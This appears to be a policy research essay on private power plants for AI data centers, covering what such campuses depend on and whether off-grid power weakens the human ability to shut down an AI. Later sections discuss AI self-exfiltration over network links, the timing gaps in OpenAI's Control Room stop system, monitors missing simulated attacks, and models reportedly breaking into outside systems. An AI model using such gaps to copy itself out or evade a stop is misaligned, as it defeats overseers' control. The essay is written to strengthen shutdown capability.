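These are good reasons to disbelieve the totals above 100 GW, but they count much less against Enverus's forecast. Cleanview counts 20.7 GW of plants operating or under construction, about three quarters of what Enverus's forecast requires, with four years to go. Thomas's June forecast of 5 to 13 GW operating by the end of 2027 also looks cautious now, since its lower end would be right only if almost nothing new opened in the next year.

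Private power has to grow very fast to keep its share. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in under a year. The 1,990 MW of private plants in June could support about 1.2 GW of computers. The amount they could support has more than doubled since then, although better counting explains part of the rise.

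### When the grid connection arrives

Many of these plants are only bridge power, meant to supply a data center until it connects to the grid. Epoch AI expects almost all data centers with private power to connect eventually. Meta's plant in Bowling Green will run without a grid connection, but satellite images show the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation. Meta has also told local officials that it will pay for substations and transmission lines.

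A site connected to the grid could still run without it if the owner kept the gas plant as backup. Thomas points out that this would save the cost of diesel generators. The owner has already paid for the plant, so keeping it costs far less than building a new one. If most owners do this, the share of AI computing that could run on private power could keep rising even as the share that normally does falls. A count of off-grid sites would leave out the connected sites that have backup plants.

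But the plant has to stay at the site and in working order, and companies that rent out generators may move them to the next customer. An owner could also save money by giving up its reserved space in the gas pipeline, or by accepting a permit that allows only a few hundred running hours a year. Either choice would leave the site little better off than one with diesel generators. Owners who lose money in every outage have a good reason to keep the full plant, but Fairwater Atlanta shows that some would rather accept the outages.

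### Outside the United States

Almost 90% of the projects that BloombergNEF counted in March were in the United States, which leaves about a dozen elsewhere. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's research, reports that data centers had 5.6 GW of on-site power under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. As far as anyone has counted, then, AI computers in other countries depend almost entirely on public grids. Epoch AI's list is also mostly American, so a private plant abroad could go unnoticed for longer than Novva's did in Utah.

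Ireland may be an early exception, because its energy regulator decided in late 2025 that new data centers must provide enough generation or batteries, on site or nearby, to match their grid demand. The rule is meant to support the grid. Batteries would keep a data center running for only hours, but one with its own gas plant might be able to run without the grid.

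## What a campus with its own power still needs from outside

The roughly 3 GW of AI computers that could run without the grid would still depend on outsiders for much besides electricity. A campus with 1 GW of computers, its own power plant and a secure fuel supply would hold at least 500,000 chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a current rack of computers draws 120 to 140 kW, and Nvidia fits 72 chips into such a rack.

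The table gives rough estimates of how long a cutoff would have to last before the campus lost a tenth of its computing. The rest of this section explains these estimates.

| Need | Amount | Usual supplier | Time to lose a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network links | Two or three fiber routes | Telecom companies | Seconds for outside users, but work on site can continue |
| Water, if the site cools by evaporation | 9 million gallons a day | City utility or wells | Hours to days |
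| Technicians and guards | A few hundred people | The owner and contractors | One to five months, if the owner kept running without them |
| Money | About $150 million a month | Tenants and lenders | One to several months |
| Chips and other computer parts | About 25,000 chips a year | Nvidia and other designers, mostly through one manufacturer | About two years |
| Coolant and pump parts | About 1,000 pumps | Cooling equipment makers | Three to four years |
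| Transformers and switchgear | About 500 transformers | Electrical equipment makers | About ten years |

Only the first two cutoffs would do serious damage within minutes or days. The others would mostly wear the campus down.

### Network links

A campus that answers users' questions needs little bandwidth. If each of its 500,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) a second, the campus would send out 16 gigabits of text a second. One modern pair of fibers could carry 50 times that, which leaves room for images and overhead. Owners lease several fiber routes in case a digger cuts one.

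If the telecom companies disabled every network route to the campus, customers would lose service immediately, but the chips would still have power, and a training run with its data on site could continue. Bitcoin mining, by contrast, needs regular contact with the rest of the network, so miners in Kazakhstan had to stop during the 2022 internet shutdown.

A training run spread over several campuses would lose any campus that stopped communicating with the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta in which separate groups of chips train on different data and regularly combine their results. If one group drops out, the others continue. Meta designed the method for neighboring buildings, but it could also help distant campuses keep training when one drops out.

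Anyone trying to isolate an AI system would also have to find the low-bandwidth connections. A 100-megabit-per-second satellite link is too slow for running a large AI business, but it could transfer a one-terabyte model off the site in about 22 hours.

### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Evaporating water to remove 1 GW of heat takes about 9 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 90,000 people might use. The local water utility could shut off the supply, and a 5-million-gallon tank would then last about 13 hours. Many newer sites instead circulate the same water through closed pipes and cool it with fans. These sites use more electricity on hot days but need little new water, so the utility has almost no control over them.

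A circulation failure becomes a problem within minutes at either kind of site. If the pipes held 1 million gallons of water and the outdoor coolers stopped, the chips would warm the water by 20 degrees Celsius in just over five minutes. If the pumps stopped too, the chips would overheat much sooner. An outsider could cause either failure only by gaining access to the cooling controls, which some manufacturers monitor remotely.

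Hot chips slow down before they shut off. Belotti and Chang (2025), in *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, report that one cloud company's chips reached 94°C and ran at about half their peak speed. Performance began to fall in the mid-70s Celsius. The problem lasted for months, so a campus with poor cooling can keep running at reduced speed for a long time.

Cooling rarely fails at a well-run site. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, and cooling failures caused only 2 of them. But a cooling failure can stop a whole building, as one may have done in Abilene.

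### Technicians and guards

The same training job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, the 1 GW campus would have about 144 a day, assuming eight chips per server. Many of these interruptions leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting this way could fix 73%.

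On those figures, between 39 and 111 servers a day would need more than a restart. If nobody attended to them, a tenth of the campus would be out of use in two to five months. Newer chips could shorten that time. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the software company Lablup counts 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, about twice Meta's rate per server. At that rate, the shortest estimate would fall to about a month, though this is pessimistic because remote resets would restore some machines.

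Software can keep a job running while broken machines accumulate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 89 of 99 recorded failures in one large training deployment were resolved automatically. It attributes most of the server failures to power faults, which the company that supplied the computers fixed. A developer that rents its computers may therefore depend on outside technicians to repair them.

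If each of the 111 servers took a technician two hours, the campus would need about 28 technicians working each day, which means about 40 on the payroll to cover days off. It would also need people around the clock to run the cooling and electrical equipment. Staffing one guard post at all hours takes about five people, so 20 posts would need about 100. Contractors often supply the guards. If the guards left, the computers would keep running, but protesters, thieves or police could get in more easily.

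A mass walkout would probably stop the campus much sooner than the repair figures suggest, because few owners or insurers would leave billions of dollars of equipment running with nobody there to deal with a leak or a fire.

### Money and contracts

Holbrook and colleagues say that a data center with its own power commonly costs more than $20 million per MW, or $20 billion for 1 GW, when one developer supplies both. An owner that borrowed all of that at 8% would owe about $133 million a month in interest, plus about $21 million for gas at $3.50 per thousand cubic feet. If its only tenant stopped paying, the owner could run out of cash within months unless it had large reserves.

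After a default, creditors would usually try to keep the campus running by selling it or finding a new tenant, since idle computers earn nothing. Withholding money therefore works better for changing who controls a campus than for shutting it down. A government order freezing the owner's accounts could work faster, because it would also scare off suppliers.

The customer often signs one contract for the building and another for the power, as Oracle has at some of its sites for OpenAI. If either is late, the customer may have to pay for the other while it sits unused. Companies such as VoltaGrid sell power under long-term contracts that guarantee capacity and reliability. Breaking such a contract is costly for the power company, but it can normally suspend service if the customer stops paying.

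xAI has fewer outsiders to satisfy at its power plant, which it built for its own use. Holbrook and colleagues think it probably paid with shareholders' money instead of loans. OpenAI is more exposed, since its two off-grid campuses in Texas and New Mexico account for more than $150 billion of its contracted spending with Oracle.

### How often AI chips break

A training job can stop hundreds of times without permanently losing many chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure destroyed a chip, 29% of the chips would be gone in a year.

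The list for the smaller job gives a better estimate. It includes 214 interruptions caused by GPU processors, memory or temperature, and 122 from a category that covers both GPUs and storage drives. At the stated daily rate, the list covers about 74 days. If all 336 interruptions had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been about 5%, but the real loss was probably lower.

The lowest measured rate of GPU loss, 0.8% a year, comes from old hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU model Nvidia introduced in 2017. Only 8 of 58 incidents required a new part: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

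Figures from before 2025 are higher and are best treated as historical. Lockwood summarizes data Meta published in 2024 on a 54-day training run for Llama 3, in which about 16,000 chips had 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults. On the same harsh assumption, that is 9% of the chips a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, cites the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years between 2012 and 2019. At a constant failure rate, 30% would fail each year. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer, so the original chips may have been unusually bad.

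Chips fail most often when they are new. Dylan Patel said that about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to be removed after installation, though some only need to be plugged back in. Refusing to replace faulty parts would therefore hurt a new campus more than an established one.

Chips that don't fail early can run for many years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. Google has said that some of its own AI chips were still fully in use after eight years. Both companies benefit if people believe their chips last, because they can then spread the cost over more years.

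### A 100,000-chip cluster without spares

If a share *r* of the working chips fails for good each year, the number left after *t* years is

100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Annual loss | Basis | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Second-hand V100s, rounded up | 99,000 | 98,000 | 97,000 |
| 5% | Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 95,000 | 90,300 | 85,700 |
| 9% | Llama 3, 2024 | 91,000 | 82,800 | 75,400 |
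| 30% | Titan, 2012–2019 | 70,000 | 49,000 | 34,300 |

The 5% row is the best guide to a modern cluster, though it probably somewhat overstates how often the chips themselves fail. At that rate, the owner would still have about 86% of the original cluster after three years without new chips.

Using the surviving chips would take work, because one dead chip can disable a whole server. If chips failed at random, 66% of eight-chip servers would have all their chips working after one year, and 44% after two. Technicians could move good chips between broken servers or run some servers with seven chips.

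Failures tend to recur on the same machines. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, ranked servers by their past faults and found that 64% of later failures occurred in the 5% ranked riskiest. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. An owner could strip the worst machines for parts and keep most of the rest intact.

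Other parts fail too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and network switches fail each month. With one link per chip, that would be 57 failures a month in this cluster. Dylan Patel considers the optical parts in these links less reliable than GPUs, but many that fail need only cleaning or reconnecting.

Losing access to repairs could do more damage than losing access to new chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Without any repairs, 22% to 46% of the hardware would be out of use after a year.

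### Why so few companies can supply new chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the advanced AI chips used outside China and rely on one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of the chips in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML makes about 60 a year, and each machine needs around 18 precisely layered mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processors.

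A data center that buys chips from both Nvidia and AMD still depends on TSMC, which makes chips for both companies. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD chips to training systems that had used only Nvidia's. Meta had to adapt its monitoring and power controls, and has cut the new chips' failure rate to less than half its peak. Using both suppliers gives Meta some protection against a dispute with Nvidia.

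Dylan Patel estimated that without Taiwan, Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 to 20 GW of new AI computing a year, instead of the hundreds expected by 2030. That would severely limit expansion, but if the 1 GW campus lost 5% of its chips a year, it would need only 25,000 replacements, or about 50 MW. Intel and Samsung could supply that with less than 1% of their AI output, if they chose to. Replacing 5% of all the world's AI computers would take about 1.7 GW a year.

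A company cut off from new chips would fall behind its competitors long before its existing chips wore out. Its current AI models would still work, so a chip embargo is a reasonable way to slow a developer down, but it would do very little to stop a dangerous system that is already running.

### Pumps, coolant and transformers

Liquid-cooled chips sit under metal plates with narrow channels for the coolant, usually treated water or water mixed with glycol. Pumps push the coolant through the racks and a heat exchanger. At 2 MW per pumping unit, the campus would need 500 units, typically with two pumps each so that cooling continues if one fails. If a tenth of the pumps failed each year and nobody replaced them, a tenth of the units would have no working pump after about three and a half years.

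Filters and chemicals would run out earlier, and neglected coolant can corrode metal or clog the channels it flows through. Many industrial companies make substitutes, so a boycott by the original suppliers would inconvenience the campus more than threaten it. A supplier of specialized seals or control boards would have somewhat more influence.

Transformers last much longer. The campus would need about 500 units of 2.5 MW to bring the plant's voltage down to a level the computers' power supplies can use. If 1% failed each year, it would lose five. Losing a large transformer that serves several buildings would be far more serious because a replacement can take years to arrive, so a careful owner would keep a spare. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, Schneider Electric and Eaton are among the main makers of transformers and switchgear, the breakers and switches that direct the power.

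### Stockpiles and robots

Operators already keep spare machines, but usually for routine failures. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers out of 63, or about 5%. Cui (2025) estimated in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. If a campus lost 5% of its chips each year, spares equal to 10% of the chips would last two years.

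For the 1 GW campus, that means 50,000 chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, they would cost $2 billion, and storing them unused would forgo over $1 billion a year in rent. Most owners would rather use the chips now and accept a smaller campus if supplies stopped. It is much easier to justify storing cheap parts such as pumps, cables and network cards, but it is hard to know which parts to buy. Cui found GPU memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, whereas memory was the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's job.

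Software already reduces the need for people to respond quickly. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, 2026) tested a system at ByteDance that predicts four kinds of GPU fault. It caught between a third and four fifths of the faults, depending on the kind, typically 17 to 36 hours ahead. That leaves time to move work to another machine, but someone still has to repair the faulty one.

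Robots do much less of the physical work. In 2021, Novva introduced four-legged robots to patrol and check temperatures at its gas-powered data center in Utah. Dylan Patel expects robots to help build data centers, but thinks factory-built sections will save more labor. These sections could also simplify repairs, because a crew could swap a whole unit and send the broken one away. The campus would then need fewer technicians on site but depend more on the factory.

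## Does private power weaken human control over AI?

Withholding chips or spare pumps would take years to reduce a campus's computing capacity, so in an emergency people would have to stop its software or cut its network links or electricity. If the campus has its own power plant, disconnecting it from the grid may not stop any of its computers. How much that matters depends on how useful the grid operator's power to disconnect a campus was in the first place, and on what else could stop the computers.

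### A switch outside the software

In 2023 Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that governments should have a plan for cutting power to the biggest AI data centers (The Daily Wire's *Musk* includes a transcript). He expected the most powerful AI to run in a limited number of places, each with around 100,000 powerful computers and enough heat to be detected from space. He wanted "some kind of hardware off switch" in case people lost control of such a system and passwords and software commands no longer worked. xAI, which Musk also founded in 2023, now runs more private generation for AI than any other company, including turbines at Southaven that no utility could shut off.

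The main argument for a manual power breaker is that it fails for different reasons than software does. The same computer systems may control who can use a model, monitor what it does and restart it after a crash. An AI or an intruder that took over those systems could disable several safeguards at once, but someone could still open the breaker by hand.

A made-up example shows how much a power switch could reduce risk. Suppose the software stop fails in 5% of emergencies and cutting the power fails in 20%. If the two failures are unrelated, both fail in 1% of emergencies. If whatever causes the software stop to fail also disables the power switch half the time, both fail in 2.5%, which is still half the failure rate of software alone.

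Needing electricity also makes a takeover harder to plan. An AI that could escape human control through software alone could act immediately, but one that also had to secure fuel and win over the people who run the plant would need more time, and each step would give someone a chance to notice. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide (power, data centers, networks, robots and factories) and argues that credible plans to cut them off could deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

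All this assumes that somebody has the legal right to cut the power. Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off bitcoin miners for a week, but US law gives nobody a clear right to cut off a data center because of what an AI model does. So far, private power has mostly removed a physical ability that American officials had no clear authority to use for this purpose. That is still a loss, because even if Congress created the authority, which it could do in days, a utility could not quickly gain control over a campus it has no wires to.

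### Backup generators, copies and bystanders

Even if data centers had no private power plants, cutting off the grid would often fail to shut down an AI model. Most grid-supplied data centers have generators that can run for a day or two. A popular model also runs at many sites at once, so "there's no single plug to pull," in the words of Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

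RAND, an American research institute, has studied the worst version of this problem, an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three drastic responses:

- exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ground, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area;
- shutting down the global internet;
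- releasing specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) describes a study which found that none of the options it examined for use against AI is reliable and that all of them risk severe damage to everyone else.

RAND has also run an exercise on such a crisis four times, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the president's top security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. A simulated week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer systems. Many participants thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected systems, and said the United States had not done the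 thinking or built the capabilities for one.

The scenario's designers had the AI spread before anyone identified it, so the exercise offers little evidence about a model that is still on one campus. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns more narrowly that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before people detect the problem. That risk is a good reason to act early, for example by cutting the power.

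The harm to bystanders depends on how widely officials cut the power. A large campus usually has its own substation, so a utility can disconnect it without cutting power to any homes. Gruetzemacher reserves wider power shutdowns for the gravest emergencies, because they could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Shutting down a single campus could also harm bystanders, because several companies and their customers may share its computers. Private power doesn't solve this problem, since the turbines at Southaven support models from three AI companies.

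### When a private plant is easier to stop

Some campuses may become easier to stop when they leave the grid. Officials can find out which company runs an off-grid gas plant's generators and which pipeline feeds them. Because the plant has only one customer, closing the last valve on that pipeline doesn't cut off any homes or hospitals.

Stopping several off-grid campuses at once is also safer than stopping several on the grid. ERCOT has to disconnect large grid customers in stages to avoid a blackout, but off-grid campuses could all stop together without affecting anyone else's power supply.

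An off-grid gas campus may also have less backup power. Diesel generators can often power an entire grid-supplied site, but the few at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County are meant only for restarting the power plant. If the gas supply stopped, nearly all the computers would soon shut down.

But these advantages disappear at a campus with a grid connection and a full-size plant, because officials would have to cut off both. Many owners of bridge power will be in this position if they keep their generators after they connect to the grid. The advantages also depend on the fuel, because officials can't cut off sunlight, and a reactor may already hold more than a year's supply of uranium.

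### What private power protects

Data centers with their own power can keep useful AI running when the grid fails. Hospitals, utilities and the people who defend computer networks may increasingly rely on AI, and they would need it most during a storm or an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue for a more resilient AI ecosystem as part of a plan to avoid disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people at any intellectual task. They intend the strategy to work however quickly AI advances.

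Private plants can also help the public. A 1 GW campus that normally uses the grid but can run on its own plant could disconnect during a winter storm and leave 1 GW for other customers. The federal government sought a similar effect in January 2026, when it let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers.

The protection is far from complete. A blackout can also cut off a plant's gas, as happened during the Texas freeze of 2021, and the off-grid turbines in Virginia failed because of a fault on site.

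Independence from the grid would be dangerous if officials ever had to black out a region to stop an AI, because homes would lose power while an off-grid campus kept running. Gruetzemacher wants more backup power for essential services, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that people could get through it. Backup power for the AI itself makes leaders less willing to order one.

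However, a campus can be built to survive a blackout and still let people shut it down deliberately. Its generators would protect it from the blackout just as well with a manual switch between them and the computers.

### Would the company stop its own model?

The power supply matters much less if the company running an AI can stop it with software and is willing to. OpenAI has built a central system for this. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, describes how it works:

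1. Other AI models monitor what a research model is reasoning and doing. If they find a problem, they alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.
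4. The software stores recent permissions for a short time to save checking each one again, which is why a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all the requests it covers until the system is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate ways to take its public services offline.

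For research models, this is faster than any method of cutting the power, and it works the same way at an off-grid campus. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system triggers the stop. Axios reports that after an alert, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous job could therefore run for about half an hour after the alert. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) also describes an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

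Monitoring may miss the problem altogether. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time. Those figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often monitoring would miss ordinary misbehavior. More encouragingly, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face.

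Control Room can also stop only jobs that request its permission, so if someone copied a model to computers outside OpenAI, it couldn't stop those copies. This is the main reason to want a second kind of switch, though cutting the power at OpenAI's campus wouldn't stop them either.

AI companies have a fairly good record of being willing to restrain their models. Anthropic disabled two leading models the day it received the government's directive in June 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because it might help with cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questions whether such restraint will last under commercial pressure. At Southaven, xAI has fought a lawsuit that could stop its turbines, but a dispute over air pollution is weak evidence of what xAI would do if Grok were out of control.

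The data center's owner and the AI company seem less likely to refuse outright to shut down than to dispute whether the danger is real. The owner would lose rent by shutting down, and the company would usually know more about its model than officials did. The RAND exercises support this worry. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and the government would have needed information from the owners of the affected networks to find out which was responsible.

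### How much time there is, and how many places

A shutdown does the most good before an AI has copied itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system is operating independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. Copying a one-terabyte model could take most of a day over a satellite link, but only 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit fiber connection. A 35-second stop might come in time, but closing a pipeline valve would probably be too late. Developers can limit how much data leaves a site, and telecom companies can cut its fiber links in seconds, so cutting the network should usually come before cutting the fuel.

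A copy of a model running somewhere else needs little power. A one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of a single modern rack, which draws about as much power as 100 American homes. A government would have the same trouble finding such racks as China had finding its bitcoin miners.

Shutting down the original campus would still help. An AI that escaped from a 1 GW campus to one rack would have less than a five-thousandth of the campus's computing capacity. It could run far fewer copies of itself, and it couldn't train a more capable successor in any reasonable time. Cutting power is therefore most useful against a large training run or thousands of copies working together, because both need big sites.

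Most AI data centers still use public grids, since private plants could power only about 9% of the world's AI computing. But Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data center would probably involve many, rather than two or three. Officials would then have to deal with both grid-fed and privately powered sites in several countries, and a plan that worked only for the grid-fed sites would not cover the others.

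### Finding the switches

Officials can find a gigawatt campus from satellite images, but it is harder to find out how to turn it off, as firefighters learned at OVHcloud's data center in Strasbourg. The batteries, gas engines and diesel generators at a campus with its own power may belong to different companies, and opening one breaker may only cause another supply to take over.

Governments are starting to collect basic information about data centers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to give regulators details such as names and addresses, according to the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). Texas collects information about large backup generators. Neither gives officials complete information about a site's power supply, and some gas plants, like Novva's in Utah, have gone entirely unnoticed. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments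 track computing resources, but someone who has to cut a site's power also needs a wiring diagram and the phone number of whoever is on shift.

### The same emergency at two campuses

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a research model on a 1 GW campus starts breaking into hospital computers. In one case, the campus uses the grid and has enough diesel generators to carry its full load. In the other, it is off-grid and runs on gas engines with no backup fuel.

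If the company cooperates and has a system like Control Room, staff stop the model within 35 seconds of deciding to, and the power supply makes no difference. If the software stop fails, staff have to turn off the computers by hand. At the grid-fed campus, having the utility cut the power would only start the diesel generators, so technicians have to open the breakers between the batteries and the data halls. A practiced crew might do this in minutes, but an unprepared one could take hours. At the off-grid campus, the plant's operators can also shut down the engines from their control room, although any large batteries still have to be disconnected or run down.

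Now suppose the company insists that its model is harmless and refuses to stop it. Officials would first need a legal order, which could take hours or weeks at either campus. Their best next step would be to have the telecom companies cut the network links, which would end the attack on the hospitals but leave the model running. At the grid-fed campus, the utility could open its breaker in minutes, but the computers would run on diesel for another day or two, or longer if fuel trucks got through. At the off-grid campus, the power plant's operators might obey the order even if the AI company didn't. If they also refused, the pipeline company could close its valve, and the gas left in the pipe would last about an hour at a site like Project Jupiter.

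| | Grid-fed campus with diesel backup | Off-grid gas campus |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates and software works | 35 seconds after the decision | 35 seconds after the decision |
| Company cooperates but software fails | Minutes to hours | Minutes, or longer with large batteries |
| Company refuses | One to two days after an order | About an hour after an order |

The off-grid campus is easier to stop against its owner's will, the opposite of what Musk's proposal would suggest. But this depends on the equipment. If outside supplies were cut, a grid-fed site with no backup, like Microsoft's in Atlanta, would stop almost immediately. A gas campus with large diesel tanks could run for days, and one with enough solar panels could run indefinitely.

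Private power therefore weakens outside control in some cases, mainly when it gives a campus a second full supply or when nobody can withhold the fuel quickly. A campus that relies on a single gas pipeline is about as easy to cut off as one that relies on the grid, and sometimes easier. In every version of this emergency, the type of power matters less than either the company's cooperation or officials' ability to get an order in minutes instead of weeks.

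### Keeping both the power and the switch

The simplest improvement is a manual disconnect that cuts off a site's computers from all of its power sources, including batteries. It should leave the cooling pumps, lights and fire alarms running. The equipment is ordinary, but crews would have to practice using it. Turning off a whole 1 GW campus for a four-hour test would lose about $5 million in rent, or 0.05% of a year's total. Testing one building at a time would disrupt customers less.

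The disconnect should be hard to operate remotely, because a remote switch could itself become a target. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to tamper with the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A switch that needs two people on site would be slower but much safer.

Gruetzemacher recommends that emergency breakers disconnect the system if they fail or someone compromises them. That suits software like Control Room, because staff can restart the jobs once it is working again. The same design is riskier for a campus's main power. If a broken signal cable could turn off 1 GW of computers, so could a storm or a saboteur, and the campus would lose much of the protection its private plant was supposed to provide. For the main power, a manual switch that crews test regularly is probably the better trade-off.

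Crews also need a plan for turning the computers back on. Gruetzemacher points out that restoring power before removing the threat recreates the original problem, and suggests a safe mode for restarting AI data centers. Investigators would want the model and its records intact, so staff should save them first if there is time.

Officials also need to know what is on the site. A useful disclosure would list each power source, how long it can run alone, where someone can disconnect it and who is on call. This would take a developer very little work, since its engineers already have the information. Regulators would have to keep the disclosure confidential, because an attacker could use it too. They would also need updates, especially when a temporary plant becomes permanent backup.

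A legal duty to shut down should apply regardless of how a data center gets its electricity. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, proposed such a duty in 2026. His amendment, published by the UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow ministers to be given the authority to order a data center or an AI system to shut down in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. If an operator disobeyed, officials could close the building or turn off the systems themselves. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

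The amendment has a gap like the one in the American AI Kill Switch Act. The emergency has to involve an AI system available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a research model that had escaped from a test might not count.

In September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea, replying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its reason was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarizes a BBC report.

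That objection is fair for a country that hosts few of the world's biggest AI data centers, but it is much weaker in the United States, which hosts most of them. Even in Britain, a shutdown power would help if the dangerous system were running there. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October the government had proposed a clause giving it broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

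The American bill would protect bystanders better than a simple off switch. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider smaller steps, such as limiting a model's computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The department must also consider whether each step could disrupt critical infrastructure. But DW notes that the bill's kill switch isn't physical, so it would depend on the company's software still working.

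A switch inside the chips would cover that case. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid license. The restriction would work the same way in Shackelford County as on a public grid. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden it against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require it. Millions of existing chips would keep running without it for years.

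Until then, a shutdown law should also cover the company that runs the power plant, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not do. Lawmakers could require anyone who sells power directly to a large AI campus to cut power to the computers when the government issues a valid order, and protect the seller from lawsuits for breaking its contract. The seller would also have to join the drills, so that the staff on duty would know whose order to obey and which breakers to open.
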